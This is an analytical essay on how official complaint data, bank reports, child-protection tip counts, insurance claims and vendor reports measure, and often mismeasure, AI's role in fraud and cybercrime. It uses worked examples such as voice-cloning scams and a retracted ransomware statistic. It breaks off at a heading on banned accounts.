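Investment fraud is by far the costliest of the common types, and it makes up 19% of the complaints that mention AI but only 7% of the others. Investment complaints that don't mention AI involve a typical loss of $116,800, and the average for all other types is $13,000. If complaints that mention AI had these same losses for each type, they would still average about $33,300, because so many of them are about investments. Their actual average is $39,900, which is 1.2 times as high, compared with a ratio of 2 before this correction. Repeating the calculation for all 26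 crime types in the FBI's list gives 1.21. If the ratio is treated as a relative risk, about $440 million of the $893 million would be extra using the crude ratio, and about $150 million using the corrected one.

The ratio of 1.2 is mostly due to investment fraud. In tech support and romance fraud, the average loss is smaller in complaints that mention AI than in the rest. In business email compromise the average is much higher, but it is based on only 135 complaints, and one theft of $14 million would explain the whole difference. Thefts on roughly that scale do happen, and the FBI describes a city government in Oregon that reported losing over $6 million to a single fraud of this kind.

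For investment fraud, a gap of about $28,000 per victim remains, and AI might explain it by making the fraudsters more convincing or better at finding rich people. Cryptocurrency might also explain it, because cryptocurrency losses are large on average and about 34% of the complaints that mention AI also mention cryptocurrency, compared with 18% of the rest. Large losses might also make victims more likely to mention AI. Someone who has lost $300,000 has more reason than someone who has lost $300 to work out how the fraud operated and describe it at length, and a longer complaint is more likely to contain the keyword.

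According to PPC Land, people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the complaints that mention AI and lost $352 million. That is about $112,000 each, nearly three times the average for all IC3 complainants in that age group. But age can't explain the high overall average for complaints that mention AI, because older people file a smaller share of those complaints than of complaints in general (14% against 20%). The older victims who mention AI may be the ones who encountered investment fraud.

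All of this concerns only the average loss per victim. If AI let the bail gang make three times as many calls with the same script, three times as many fathers would lose $15,000 each. Total losses would triple, but a comparison of average losses would show no effect.

### Losses that nobody reports

Many victims never complain. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) gives fear and embarrassment as reasons, and the FBI says that shame often stops victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from asking for help. Some people try to report but fail. In July 2026, the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating its staff and using AI-generated videos and fake copies of the IC3 website to collect personal details from people who had already been victims.

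Surveys suggest that most fraud goes unreported. Research at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found that 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies. The UK's National Crime Agency has estimated that victims report about 14% of frauds. Dividing recorded losses by rates like these is a questionable way to estimate the total. It would turn the $893 million into $6.4 billion at 14% and $18.6 billion at 4.8%.

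The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total by a little over seven, and the same scaling puts AI-related losses at $6.3 billion. The press release says that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, which could lead readers to add that amount to the $148 billion. The $148 billion should already include it, because the AI label only describes complaints that IC3 counts in its total.

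Dividing reported losses by the share of victims who report is a risky way to estimate total losses. If nine of ten victims lose $100 each and say nothing, while the tenth loses $10,000 and complains, the reporting rate is 10%, but the complaint covers 92% of the money. Dividing by the reporting rate would give losses of $100,000 instead of the true $10,900. If people with big losses are more likely to complain, as seems likely, a factor of seven is too high, and a factor of 21 is much too high. However, the rates cover reports to various bodies, so the rate for IC3 alone could be lower, which would raise the estimate.

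Under-reporting affects the estimate of total losses more than the estimate of AI's share. If victims report 14% of both AI-related and other losses, the 4.3% share is unaffected. But they might report more of their AI-related losses, perhaps because falling for a deepfake is less embarrassing than falling for a badly spelled email. If they reported 20% of those losses and 14% of the rest, AI's share of all losses, reported and unreported, would be 3%. Nobody seems to know which kind of loss is reported more often. Victims who never realise they have been defrauded won't report at all, and AI may be good at keeping them from realising. When the FBI contacted 3,780 people whom cryptocurrency scammers were targeting in 2025, 78% were unaware of it.

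Victimisation surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a random sample of the public what has happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. The Crime Survey for England and Wales does this for fraud. Such a survey can also ask about failed attempts, and so measure how many people were targeted, which complaints don't show. For example, if 30% of people received a call from a fake relative and 0.1% paid, the success rate is one in 300. If interviewers repeat the same questions every year, a change in the answers is less likely than a change in complaint counts to come from a new keyword or a publicity campaign.

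However, surveys measure rare and expensive crimes poorly. If one adult in 10,000 loses money to a cloned voice each year, a survey of 30,000 people will find about three victims. In a US survey of that size, each respondent stands for roughly 8,700 adults, so one person who lost $500,000 would add over $4 billion to the national estimate. Respondents also can't tell a clone from a mimic any better than the father could. Surveys can therefore correct the count of frauds much more easily than the count of frauds that involved AI.

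### Reports from banks

Banks also report these crimes. In the United States, they file suspicious-activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. On November 13, 2024, FinCEN issued an alert on deepfake fraud (FinCEN, 2026). According to *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, criminals were making fake identity documents, photographs and videos to get into other people's accounts or open new ones. The alert asked banks to include a set key term in their reports of such cases so that FinCEN could find them.

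When a criminal opens an account with a fake driving licence, the bank has better evidence of AI use than most fraud victims do, because it holds the uploaded image and a specialist can examine it for signs of AI generation. But criminals forged and stole documents long before image generators existed. CU Times (2024), which covers credit unions, reports FinCEN's view that generative AI has cut the time and money it takes to produce a convincing fake identity. To estimate the extra losses from this, we would need to know how many of the accounts criminals would otherwise have opened with an ordinary forgery, or rented from someone such as a student for $200.

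FinCEN said that it had seen more of these reports from 2023 onwards, so the increase started before the alert. Later changes in the number will be harder to interpret, because bank staff learn from the alert what to look for and what to call it. The investment scams run from compounds in Southeast Asia give some idea of the size of this effect. FinCEN warned banks about these scams in 2023. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (Greig, 2026) describes FinCEN's later study of more than 33,000 reports, which about 1,300 institutions filed between September 2023 and December 2025, with losses of about $12.7 billion. Reports grew by nearly 11% a month. If that growth compounded over the whole period, the monthly number would have risen about sixteenfold, while investment fraud complaints to IC3 less than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Most of the rise in bank reports must then have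 come from banks getting better at filing them.

Greig also notes that a financial institution typically sees only one phase of a scam. In the bail fraud, the father's bank would see a regular customer withdraw $15,000 of his own money, with genuine identification and a plausible reason, so it would have nothing artificial to detect. A deepfake count from banks will therefore include many false identity documents and very few imitated relatives, while IC3's count tends to have the opposite mix. Adding the two would also count some losses twice, because FinCEN tells victims both to contact their bank immediately and to file a complaint with IC3 or the Secret Service.

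Banks' own use of AI can also raise the number of reports. Banks filed a record 4.1 million suspicious-activity reports in 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024. Thomson Reuters expects that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will cause a surge in filings and worries that many will be noise. A bank that buys software to draft its reports may file twice as many next year even if the number of criminals among its customers stays the same. An analyst who saw reports rise with the spread of AI would then be right that AI was the cause, but the increase would come from the bank's use of AI rather than criminals' use of it.

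### A million reports from one company

The most striking failure of an official AI count so far comes from child protection. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US technology companies must report such material when they become aware of it. NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and received 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These figures could easily be misread as showing that offenders had started to use AI on an enormous scale.

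Of the 1.5 million, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million to Amazon, which had scanned the data it used to train its AI models and reported the suspected abuse material it found. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes this material as overwhelmingly known images (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). The children in such images are real and the abuse is as serious as any other, but AI didn't produce the images and no offender had used AI. The only connection to AI was that the images were in data intended for training a model.

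According to Techdirt, nearly 80% of the "Generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material. The New York Times had cited 485,000 reports for that period and then corrected its description to cover both AI-generated material and attempts to make it, but the new description was still wrong for most of the reports. The explanation did not emerge until January 2026, when a Bloomberg investigation found that "the vast majority" of the AI-related reports had come from Amazon, as reported in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

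Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society traces the confusion to a checkbox on the CyberTipline's form. The same box covered known abuse images in a company's training data, newly generated images, and users' text prompts requesting such images. Nobody reading the form could tell these apart without further details, which Amazon did not supply. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on.

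NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of offenders possessing AI-generated abuse material, making it, or trying to. Over 7,000 of these concerned users who had generated or possessed it, so most of the 182,000 seem to be about attempts. If all of the 67,000 reports from 2024 were of the same kind, which is doubtful, the number nearly tripled in a year. That increase is worrying, but it is much smaller than the more than twentyfold rise in the headline series.

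Even the smaller increase may partly reflect better detection. Reports of child sex trafficking to the CyberTipline rose by 323% in 2025, which NCMEC attributes to a 2024 law that required companies to report trafficking for the first time. NCMEC thinks the new numbers give a more realistic picture of a problem that already existed. AI companies could produce a similar jump when they start checking their users' prompts.

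Stanford CIS argues that the form needs more detailed options, which would have let Amazon report what it had found. IC3's label is also too broad, since it covers a cloned voice, a fake trading robot and a victim's guess that AI was involved. Separate labels for "the scammer claimed to be selling AI", "the victim suspects that the scammer used AI" and "an investigator confirmed it" would take FBI analysts some time, but they would at least let someone count how many of the 22,364 complaints belong in the formula.

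## Insurance claims

Insurers check fraud claims because they may have to pay them, whereas the FBI can count a complaint without checking that it is true. Insurers also know how many customers they have, so they can calculate how often those customers are defrauded.

The father in the bail fraud would probably never appear in insurers' published figures, which mostly cover policies that businesses buy. Suppose instead that the same gang rings the clerk who pays the bills at a small town council, using the cloned voice of a builder the council regularly employs. The clerk sends £80,000 to a new account.

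### From a theft to a claim record

The town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England bought a policy that would apply to a theft like this, for £177 before tax for the year from June 2025. The policy documents (Coalition, 2026) require the council to give written notice as soon as practicable once a senior executive knows of an incident. Coalition, the company that arranged the cover, can investigate as it thinks necessary, and the council must cooperate. Coalition then has to decide whether the event was "funds transfer fraud", which the policy defines as a fraudulent electronic instruction from someone impersonating the council or one of its vendors, business partners or existing clients. The fake builder should qualify, but a stranger selling a fake investment would not.

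The council pays the first £1,000 of a claim, which insurers call the retention or deductible. The insurers pay at most £62,500 for this kind of fraud, a quarter of the policy's overall limit. The file would therefore show £80,000 stolen and £62,500 paid, and a theft of £900 would probably leave no file.

Insurers also code each claim by its cause, and most published claims statistics come from these codes. Coalition's codes record the route the fraudsters took, which is the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message. According to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), fraudsters sent instructions straight to a bank in 20% of transfer frauds in 2025, and 39% of the frauds involved no confirmed break-in to an email account.

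The clerk could mention AI when describing the call, an investigator could find signs of it in a recording, or the claims handler could pick a code for it. But the council's policy gives none of them a reason to ask whether AI was used. Its definition of funds transfer fraud includes impersonation with deepfakes, and an amendment called the "Affirmative AI Endorsement" extends the definition to any other AI technology. The council would get its £62,500 whether the voice was an AI clone or a human mimic, so Coalition can close the file once it has confirmed the theft.

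### Better evidence than complaints

Claims are still better evidence than complaints. A bank transfer leaves records that an insurer can check, and computer forensics firms often examine the victim's systems after a break-in. The insurer also knows how many customers it covers, so it can calculate a rate. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts the rate of transfer fraud claims at the insurer Coalition at 0.42% in 2025, or about one claim for every 240 policies. If the rate for the same customers doubled the next year, Coalition would know that more of them were losing money, which a rise in complaints alone would not show.

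Forensics helps much more with hacking than with phone calls. An intruder leaves traces on a computer, while a cloned voice on an ordinary phone line leaves no trace unless somebody recorded the call. Coalition's policy waives the retention for forensic work by its own team when that work leads to certain costs, such as those of a data breach, extortion or restoring data. The listed costs do not include stolen transfers.

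### One loss, two causes

Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) sorts the same losses by cause and by point of failure. Resilience insures mid-size and large companies, whose revenue averages about $2 billion, and helps them manage cyber risk. In the first half of 2026, extortion, mostly ransomware, accounted for 73% of the money lost. Social engineering, in which someone falls for a fraudulent message or call, was the point of failure for 85.3% of it. At least 58% of the money lost must therefore have come from extortion that began with a deceived employee.

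At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) describes ransomware very differently. At-Bay, an insurer that also sells security monitoring, found that 87% of its ransomware claims in 2025 began with remote access services, which let staff log in from elsewhere, and that none began with an email. Its customers are smaller than Resilience's, which may explain part of the difference. The two companies could also classify similar attacks differently. If an employee installs a fake software update that steals a password, and a gang later uses the password to log in remotely, one insurer might record a remote access failure and the other a deceived employee. If a chatbot wrote the message that led the employee to install the update, an investigator who looked only at the login would find no sign of AI.

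Resilience says that attackers have used AI to sharpen social engineering, and reports that its share of losses rose from 17.7% to 85.3% in two years. A share can rise because everything else shrank, though. In early 2024, 81.5% of Resilience's losses came through suppliers, in a period when ransomware gangs hit companies that served thousands of others. Two years later, suppliers accounted for 2.3%. Multiplying Resilience's claim rate, the share of claims with a loss and the average loss gives the actual losses per 100 policies:

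| Half-year | Social engineering, share of losses | All losses per 100 policies | Social engineering losses per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 17.7% | $2.64 million | $0.47 million |
| Second half of 2024 | 41.3% | $2.52 million | $1.04 million |
| First half of 2025 | 46.9% | $1.93 million | $0.90 million |
| Second half of 2025 | 75.2% | $1.22 million | $0.92 million |
| First half of 2026 | 85.3% | $0.73 million | $0.63 million |

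The share rose almost fivefold, but the underlying losses rose by only a third and were lower in early 2026 than in any of the previous three half-years. The latest figure will grow as Resilience settles its newest claims. Even so, this is weak evidence that AI has made deception much more costly for these companies.

Resilience also reports no losses attributable to AI, yet it describes a fraud that used cloned voices. The finance chief of a small financial firm wired money as instructed after an audio-only Microsoft Teams call in which the voices of the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussed an urgent acquisition. Resilience had the bank claw back the full amount, which presumably explains why it recorded no loss. Loss figures can omit successful frauds when the money is recovered, so a study of AI's effect should count the money that criminals took before any recovery.

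### Two insurers, opposite trends

Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) covers more than 100,000 policyholders from January to December 2025. At-Bay's study uses claims from 2021 to early 2026, more than 6,500 of them according to FF News' *1 in 3 Ransomware Claims Started with SonicWall in 2025* (2026). Their figures for 2025 show how little agreement there is, even about the direction of change:

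| 2025, with change from 2024 | Coalition | At-Bay |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud claims per policy | 0.42%, down 18% | up 1% |
| Average cost of a fraud claim | $141,000, down 14% | $123,000, up 21% |
| Ransomware claims per policy | 0.32%, about flat | up 2% |
| Average cost of a ransomware claim | $262,000, down 19% | $508,000, up 16% |

Fraud losses per policy therefore fell by about 29% at Coalition and rose by about 22% at At-Bay. Criminals could use the same AI tools against both groups of customers, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the kinds of company insured, their payment controls, or how each insurer counts costs.

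Each insurer's explanation also suits its business. Coalition credits stronger security practices and faster response, which it sells. At-Bay, which sells a service that detects fraudulent emails, says generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) lets more attackers run more convincing frauds. Both explanations could be right, but neither insurer's figures show which claims involved AI.

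At-Bay's main evidence is that the average amount stolen rose from $245,000 to $285,000, which it attributes to attackers getting better at finding rich targets and writing plausible messages. But its figures on recovered money imply that it handled fewer than 500 thefts in 2025, so the largest, at $9.65 million, adds about $20,000 to the average. The 2024 average also included a theft of over $5 million, so the comparison is not entirely unfair, but a few large cases can produce much of a change like this. Most of the growth in fraud claims per policy also came in 2022, when At-Bay's index rose from 100 to 140, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year. The index has risen only to 158 since.

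A rise in claims that coincides with improvements in AI may have another cause. At-Bay's ransomware claims rose by 53% in the second half of 2025, while criminals were gaining access to better AI. The cause was a gang called Akira, which attacked companies that used SonicWall remote access devices. At-Bay could tell because it records which devices its customers have. Without that record, the increase might easily have been mistaken for an effect of AI.

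Other insurers' figures add little support for an AI effect. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, from a company that sells cyber risk services, puts the average cost of a social engineering incident at small and mid-size companies at $74,000 in 2024, against $106,000 for 2020 to 2024. m-q.ch's *Allianz Trade claims statistics* reports that cases of "fake president" fraud in Germany, where a criminal poses as the boss, rose by 31% in 2023 while total losses fell by 55%, so the average case cost about two-thirds less. Allianz Trade, which sells fraud insurance, expected losses to more than double in 2024 and took this forecast, rather than recorded losses, as an indication that fraudsters were using AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) describes a report from the insurer Beazley that similarly presents AI-assisted impersonation as a trend that may bring more frequent claims.

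### Who is missing

The companies in these studies probably lose less to fraud than similar uninsured ones, because insurers can turn away applicants with poor security and give advice and alerts to those they accept. The studies also cover almost no households, which limits what they can show about AI harms, because investment fraud mainly hits individuals and makes up most of the losses in FBI complaints that mention AI.

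An insurer's overall claim rate also depends on its mix of customers, which changes from year to year. At Coalition, companies with over $100 million in revenue made claims at a rate of 5.72%, and those with under $25 million at 1.21%. If an insurer had only these two kinds of customer and the share of large ones rose from 5% to 10%, its overall claim rate would rise by 16% with no change in crime. A single average can also hide opposite trends among different customers. Chubb, another large insurer, found in its *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that claim frequency was at a five-year low among its mid-size and large customers in Europe and the UK, while claims from small and medium-sized businesses increased sharply.

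Policy terms can also affect the count. According to Actuarial Post's *Cyber claims report finds Ransomware stable but still costly*, Coalition introduced a lower retention for customers who report a fraudulent transfer within 72 hours. This should lead companies to claim for some small thefts they would otherwise have absorbed. Allianz Trade says that cyber insurance covers impersonation fraud only in exceptional or very limited cases, and that many insurers no longer want to cover fraud because they fear new technology will cause a wave of it. Allianz Trade has an interest in both claims, and the Barton-upon-Humber policy shows that some cyber policies do cover such fraud. But if insurers did withdraw for that reason, insured losses could fall while AI was making fraud worse.

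Outsiders can't correct for most of this, because insurers publish summaries and keep the claims private. At-Bay gives its fraud frequency only as an index, so readers can see that it rose 58% from 2021 to 2025 but can't tell what share of customers lost money.

### The voice of "Johannes"

The best-known insurance claim for a cloned voice dates from March 2019. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) reports that the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent €220,000. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes (now Allianz Trade), paid the claim in full and said that the criminals had used AI.

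The evidence that the thieves used AI was thin. The victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer Euler Hermes, believed that the criminals had used commercial voice software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real. His test shows that voice cloning was possible in 2019, but not that anyone used it in this case. *An AI first*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, quotes a Euler Hermes spokeswoman as saying that nobody had recorded the call and that the insurer did not know which software the thieves had used. The police investigation ended, and the insurer knew of no suspects.

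A request for a second payment made the victim suspicious, so he rang his real boss. The fake "Johannes" called again while they were still talking, which gave the victim a good chance to compare the voices. The likeness was probably very good, but a gifted mimic can also do a German accent. The caller also had to hold a live conversation, which would have been awkward with text-to-speech software. A clone remains possible, perhaps even likely, given that the victim had spoken to his boss a number of times.

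Even proof that the voice was cloned would not show whether the fraud would have failed without cloning. The caller used the victim's name, sent the payment details by email and set a deadline, as fraudsters did long before voice cloning. The victim found the request "rather strange", but wrote that the voice was so lifelike that he felt he had to comply. His account is some evidence that a poor imitation would have failed, but we can infer little from it about whether a good human impersonator would have failed too.

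Euler Hermes could pay the claim without establishing how the thief impersonated an executive. Its file is reliable evidence that the impersonation and the theft of €220,000 took place, but much weaker evidence of the method used.

### When the payout depends on AI

Victims have an incentive to report that criminals used AI if doing so increases their payout. Suppose Barton-upon-Humber's insurers kept the £62,500 limit for ordinary impersonation but raised it to £250,000 for deepfakes. After an £80,000 theft, the council would receive £62,500 if a person had mimicked the voice and £79,000 if the criminals had cloned it. The clerk might then become more confident that the voice had sounded artificial, and the number of recorded deepfakes would rise even if criminals' methods had not changed.

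An exclusion for AI would reverse these incentives. The insurer would want to prove that the criminals had used AI, and the customer would want to say they had not. Under English and American law, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so doubtful cases would tend to be recorded as ordinary fraud. These disputes could still be useful, because both sides would pay experts to examine the evidence, which rarely happens when a policy covers fraud with or without AI.

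In December 2025, Coalition (2025) announced an endorsement that does pay for such an examination. If a deepfake damages a customer's reputation, for instance by showing its chief executive making inflammatory remarks, the endorsement covers a written report from a deepfake forensics firm. Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that the company was acting early on a problem that would probably spread. The reports should record AI use much better than most claim files do. But they will cover public videos and recordings, which can be analysed and often involve no stolen money. Forensic examination is needed more for phone calls like the one to the council, which are harder to analyse.

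### A study that insurers could run

Insurers could start by adding a field to every fraud claim that records whether AI was used, with the options "confirmed", "likely", "no sign" and "impossible to tell". Investigators should all fill it in by the same rules, and for a random sample of claims they should search thoroughly for evidence, including in saved messages, meeting recordings and voicemails. If they looked only at claims where the customer suspected AI, they would miss cases where the customer didn't notice it, which is also the problem with the FBI's keywords. "Impossible to tell" would probably be the most common answer for emails.

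The insurers could then calculate claim rates per policy-year, meaning one policy in force for one year. Suppose customers used to report 42 frauds per 10,000 policy-years, all without AI, and now report 32 without AI and 14 with it. AI is involved in 30% of the current 46 frauds. But if nothing else has changed, AI has added only four frauds, or 9% of the current total, and the other ten frauds with AI have replaced ones that criminals used to commit without it.

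Insurers could partly control for other changes by comparing policyholders that have the same industry, size, country, payment controls and policy terms but differ in how much AI could help a fraudster. For voice cloning, they could compare companies whose executives have hours of speech online with similar companies whose executives have none. If cloning adds to losses, claims for voice impersonation should have grown faster in the first group as the tools became cheap. Companies with famous executives may attract more fraud of every kind, so insurers should also compare claims for email impersonation, which fame should raise but voice cloning should not.

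One insurer would probably be too small for this comparison. Suppose it has 50,000 customers in each group, and in a year 20 companies in the first group and 10 in the second lose money to an imitated voice. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Three insurers of that size with the same rates would have 60 and 30 such companies, a gap that chance would produce only once in several hundred tries. The insurers would have to agree on definitions and share their claims data with an independent party, and competitors have little reason to do that unless a regulator or a large reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) asks them to.

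Some insurers could also measure how often criminals attempt fraud. At-Bay's email monitoring team handled more than a million security alerts between September 2025 and March 2026. If At-Bay matched these alerts to its claims, it could estimate whether customers were losing more because they received more fraudulent emails or because they believed a larger share of them.

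## Reports by security firms and AI companies

Security firms and AI companies can see crimes that rarely reach the FBI or an insurer, including attacks that fail. A security firm's products run on its customers' computers and mail servers and send back data about what they find, called telemetry. An AI company can read what its users ask its models to do. Both publish reports based on these records, and several of the most quoted numbers about AI and crime come from those reports.

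### What each company can see

Suppose the gang that rang the town council had first sent the clerk an email from the fake builder. If the council pays a security firm to filter its mail, the firm has the message, the address it came from and perhaps a record that the clerk opened it. It can't see the gang write the email, so it has to guess from the text whether a chatbot helped. It usually won't see the £80,000 leave the council's bank account. It would know nothing about the father in the bail fraud, who has no security firm and received only phone calls.

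A company that sells voice cloning has almost the opposite information. It might see that one customer copied forty strangers' voices in an afternoon, and it knows for certain that the customer used AI. But it can't hear the phone calls or see how much cash the victims handed over. A banned customer might give up, open an account under another name, move to a competitor or run an open model on their own computer, and the company usually can't tell which.

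Security firms and AI companies don't know how many criminals there are. If an AI company bans 500 accounts for fraud, that could be most of the fraudsters who use its product or a tiny fraction of them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents combines the effects of how readily people notice and report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use does harm. In a company's own count, how many incidents get noticed and reported depends mostly on how hard the company looks. An AI company that hires more investigators will probably ban more accounts the next year, whether or not criminals use its product more.

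Better detection can also produce an upward trend by itself. Suppose chatbots write 40% of phishing emails in two successive years. In the first year, a security firm's detector recognises half of them, so it flags 20% of all phishing emails. The next year, an improved version recognises four in five and flags 32%. The firm could truthfully report that its detections of AI phishing rose by 60%, even though the criminals' behaviour had not changed. Detectors also make the opposite mistake, flagging emails that people wrote in the smooth, formulaic style associated with chatbots.

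A security firm can also correctly identify AI in malicious software but wrongly conclude that criminals are using it. ESET thought it had found criminals using the first AI-powered ransomware, which is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until they pay. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, university security researchers had created the program, which ESET called PromptLock. It contained plain-language instructions and used an open OpenAI model to write its malicious scripts as it ran. A program's file alone can't show whether anyone has used it to attack a victim.

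Lukosiute and colleagues suggest looking for AI-generated code in samples of malicious software, because they think estimates of total damage are too rough to reveal an AI effect. That seems a sensible way to track AI involvement, but a simple count of samples would give PromptLock the same weight as a program that had shut down a hospital.

### How eight gangs became 80% of ransomware

Some counts of AI involvement are so poor that there is no point in asking whether the harm would have happened without AI. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from a research group at MIT's business school, reported that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of its four authors worked at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

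The paper classed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks (80.83%) as AI-driven. It lists eight ransomware gangs as AI users, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The paper therefore counted every attack by these gangs as AI-driven, whether or not the gang used AI in that attack.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four of the gangs, which carried out 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, reports that none of the CISA advisories mention AI. For Akira, which carried out 314 attacks, the paper cites an article whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the counted attacks took place. Of the eight gangs, only FunkSec, which accounts for 2.6% of the 2,811 attacks, has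 a cited source whose title describes a gang already using AI.

The paper also defines AI very broadly. It calls WannaCry and NotPetya "AI-powered", although these were worms from 2017 that spread by copying themselves automatically. If acting without a human operator is enough, nearly every computer worm counts as AI. The paper reports a rise of over 1,000% in AI-generated phishing emails since 2022, citing a press release from the email security firm SlashNext. The press release's title gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. That figure covers phishing of every kind, and the timing is weak evidence that AI caused the rise.

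Safe Security had an interest in a frightening number, since the paper recommends AI-powered risk management. Lukosiute and colleagues describe the same problem in estimates of the total cost of cybercrime, where security vendors gain publicity from large figures. Those estimates range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. But the vendor is not solely to blame here, as the other two authors were MIT researchers and could have checked the citations.

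Others accepted the number without checking it. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote in September that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and was based on comprehensive real-world data. At the end of October, security researchers strongly criticized the paper behind the statistic. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, called its findings almost complete nonsense, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan then removed the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

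### Do scammers who pay for AI earn more?

The relative risk of 4.5 in the earlier table of AI's possible share of losses comes from a much better source, Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its findings to banks and police forces. Chainalysis compared scam operations that had links to AI vendors with operations that had none. Those with links took in an average of $3.2 million each, while those without took in $719,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis used data on known scammers who had bought AI tools with blockchain payments.

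A record of a purchase is much stronger evidence of AI involvement than a keyword in a complaint. If the operations that bought AI were otherwise like the rest, the formula for AI-tagged records would attribute 78% of their takings to AI. But the two groups are probably not alike, because a big gang has more money to spend on tools and more staff to use them. Suppose large gangs take $6 million each and small ones take $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 49% of the operations that bought AI are large and only 4% of the rest are, the average is $3.2 million for the buyers and $720,000 for the rest, which reproduces the whole gap.

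An operation's size could also affect whether Chainalysis links it to an AI vendor. Chainalysis can see the link only if it knows that the paying address belongs to a scammer, and it probably knows more of a large operation's addresses. Its knowledge of such addresses is always incomplete. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its estimate of illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, after a year of identifying more criminal addresses.

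The comparison also has an error in the other direction. Some of the operations without a link must use free chatbots or pay for AI by credit card, and including them in the comparison group makes any real effect of AI look smaller. The size of the gangs probably distorts the comparison more, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

The other figures from the comparison suggest that the gap comes mainly from the number of transfers. The operations with AI links received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*. Tom's Hardware gives their daily revenue as $4,838, compared with $518. Both ratios are about nine, so there is little sign that each victim paid more. This could be because AI lets each scammer talk to more people at once, or because the gangs that buy AI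 employ more scammers.

Chainalysis could better test whether AI increases takings, because blockchain payments carry dates. It could compare each operation's takings before and after its first AI purchase with those of similar operations that bought later. Gangs may buy tools when they are about to expand anyway, so Chainalysis should run the same comparison for other purchases, such as ready-made fake websites. If buying a website kit predicts as much growth as buying AI does, the 4.5 figure mostly reflects differences between gangs that buy tools and gangs that don't.

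### How a figure comes to look official

Infosecurity Magazine attributed the 4.5 figure to Chainalysis as a claim, but other outlets were less careful. Although Chainalysis had measured revenue, PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reported that the scams were 4.5 times more profitable. Profit also depends on what the gangs spend on staff, tools and laundering. The Next Web described the same operation reaching more people and "converting more of them", but the figures can't show a higher success rate because they compare different operations and leave out everyone who ignored the scammers.

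The biggest change came in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) is an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, with a summary labelled as AI-generated. According to the summary, scammers' use of AI led to a 1,400% surge in cases and $14 billion in losses. But the 1,400% is Chainalysis's growth figure for all impersonation scams, including fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, which people can write without AI. The page carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but someone looking for a citation could easily miss it.

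A growth rate of 1,400% is also hard to interpret without the starting amount. This fifteenfold increase could be from $2 million to $30 million or from $200 million to $3 billion. The Next Web cites a growth figure of close to 500% from TRM Labs, a rival of Chainalysis, without a starting amount. New categories tend to have the largest percentage growth because they start near zero.

Vendors' conflicting figures also appear in government documents, which later writers can then cite for either number. A document on the website of the US Senate Banking Committee cites Chainalysis for the claim that Chinese money laundering networks processed over $16 billion in 2025. It then reports that TRM Labs "similarly found" that these networks had processed over $100 billion. The second figure is about six times the first, so "similarly" is misleading, though the two companies may define the networks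 differently.

### What 793 banned accounts show

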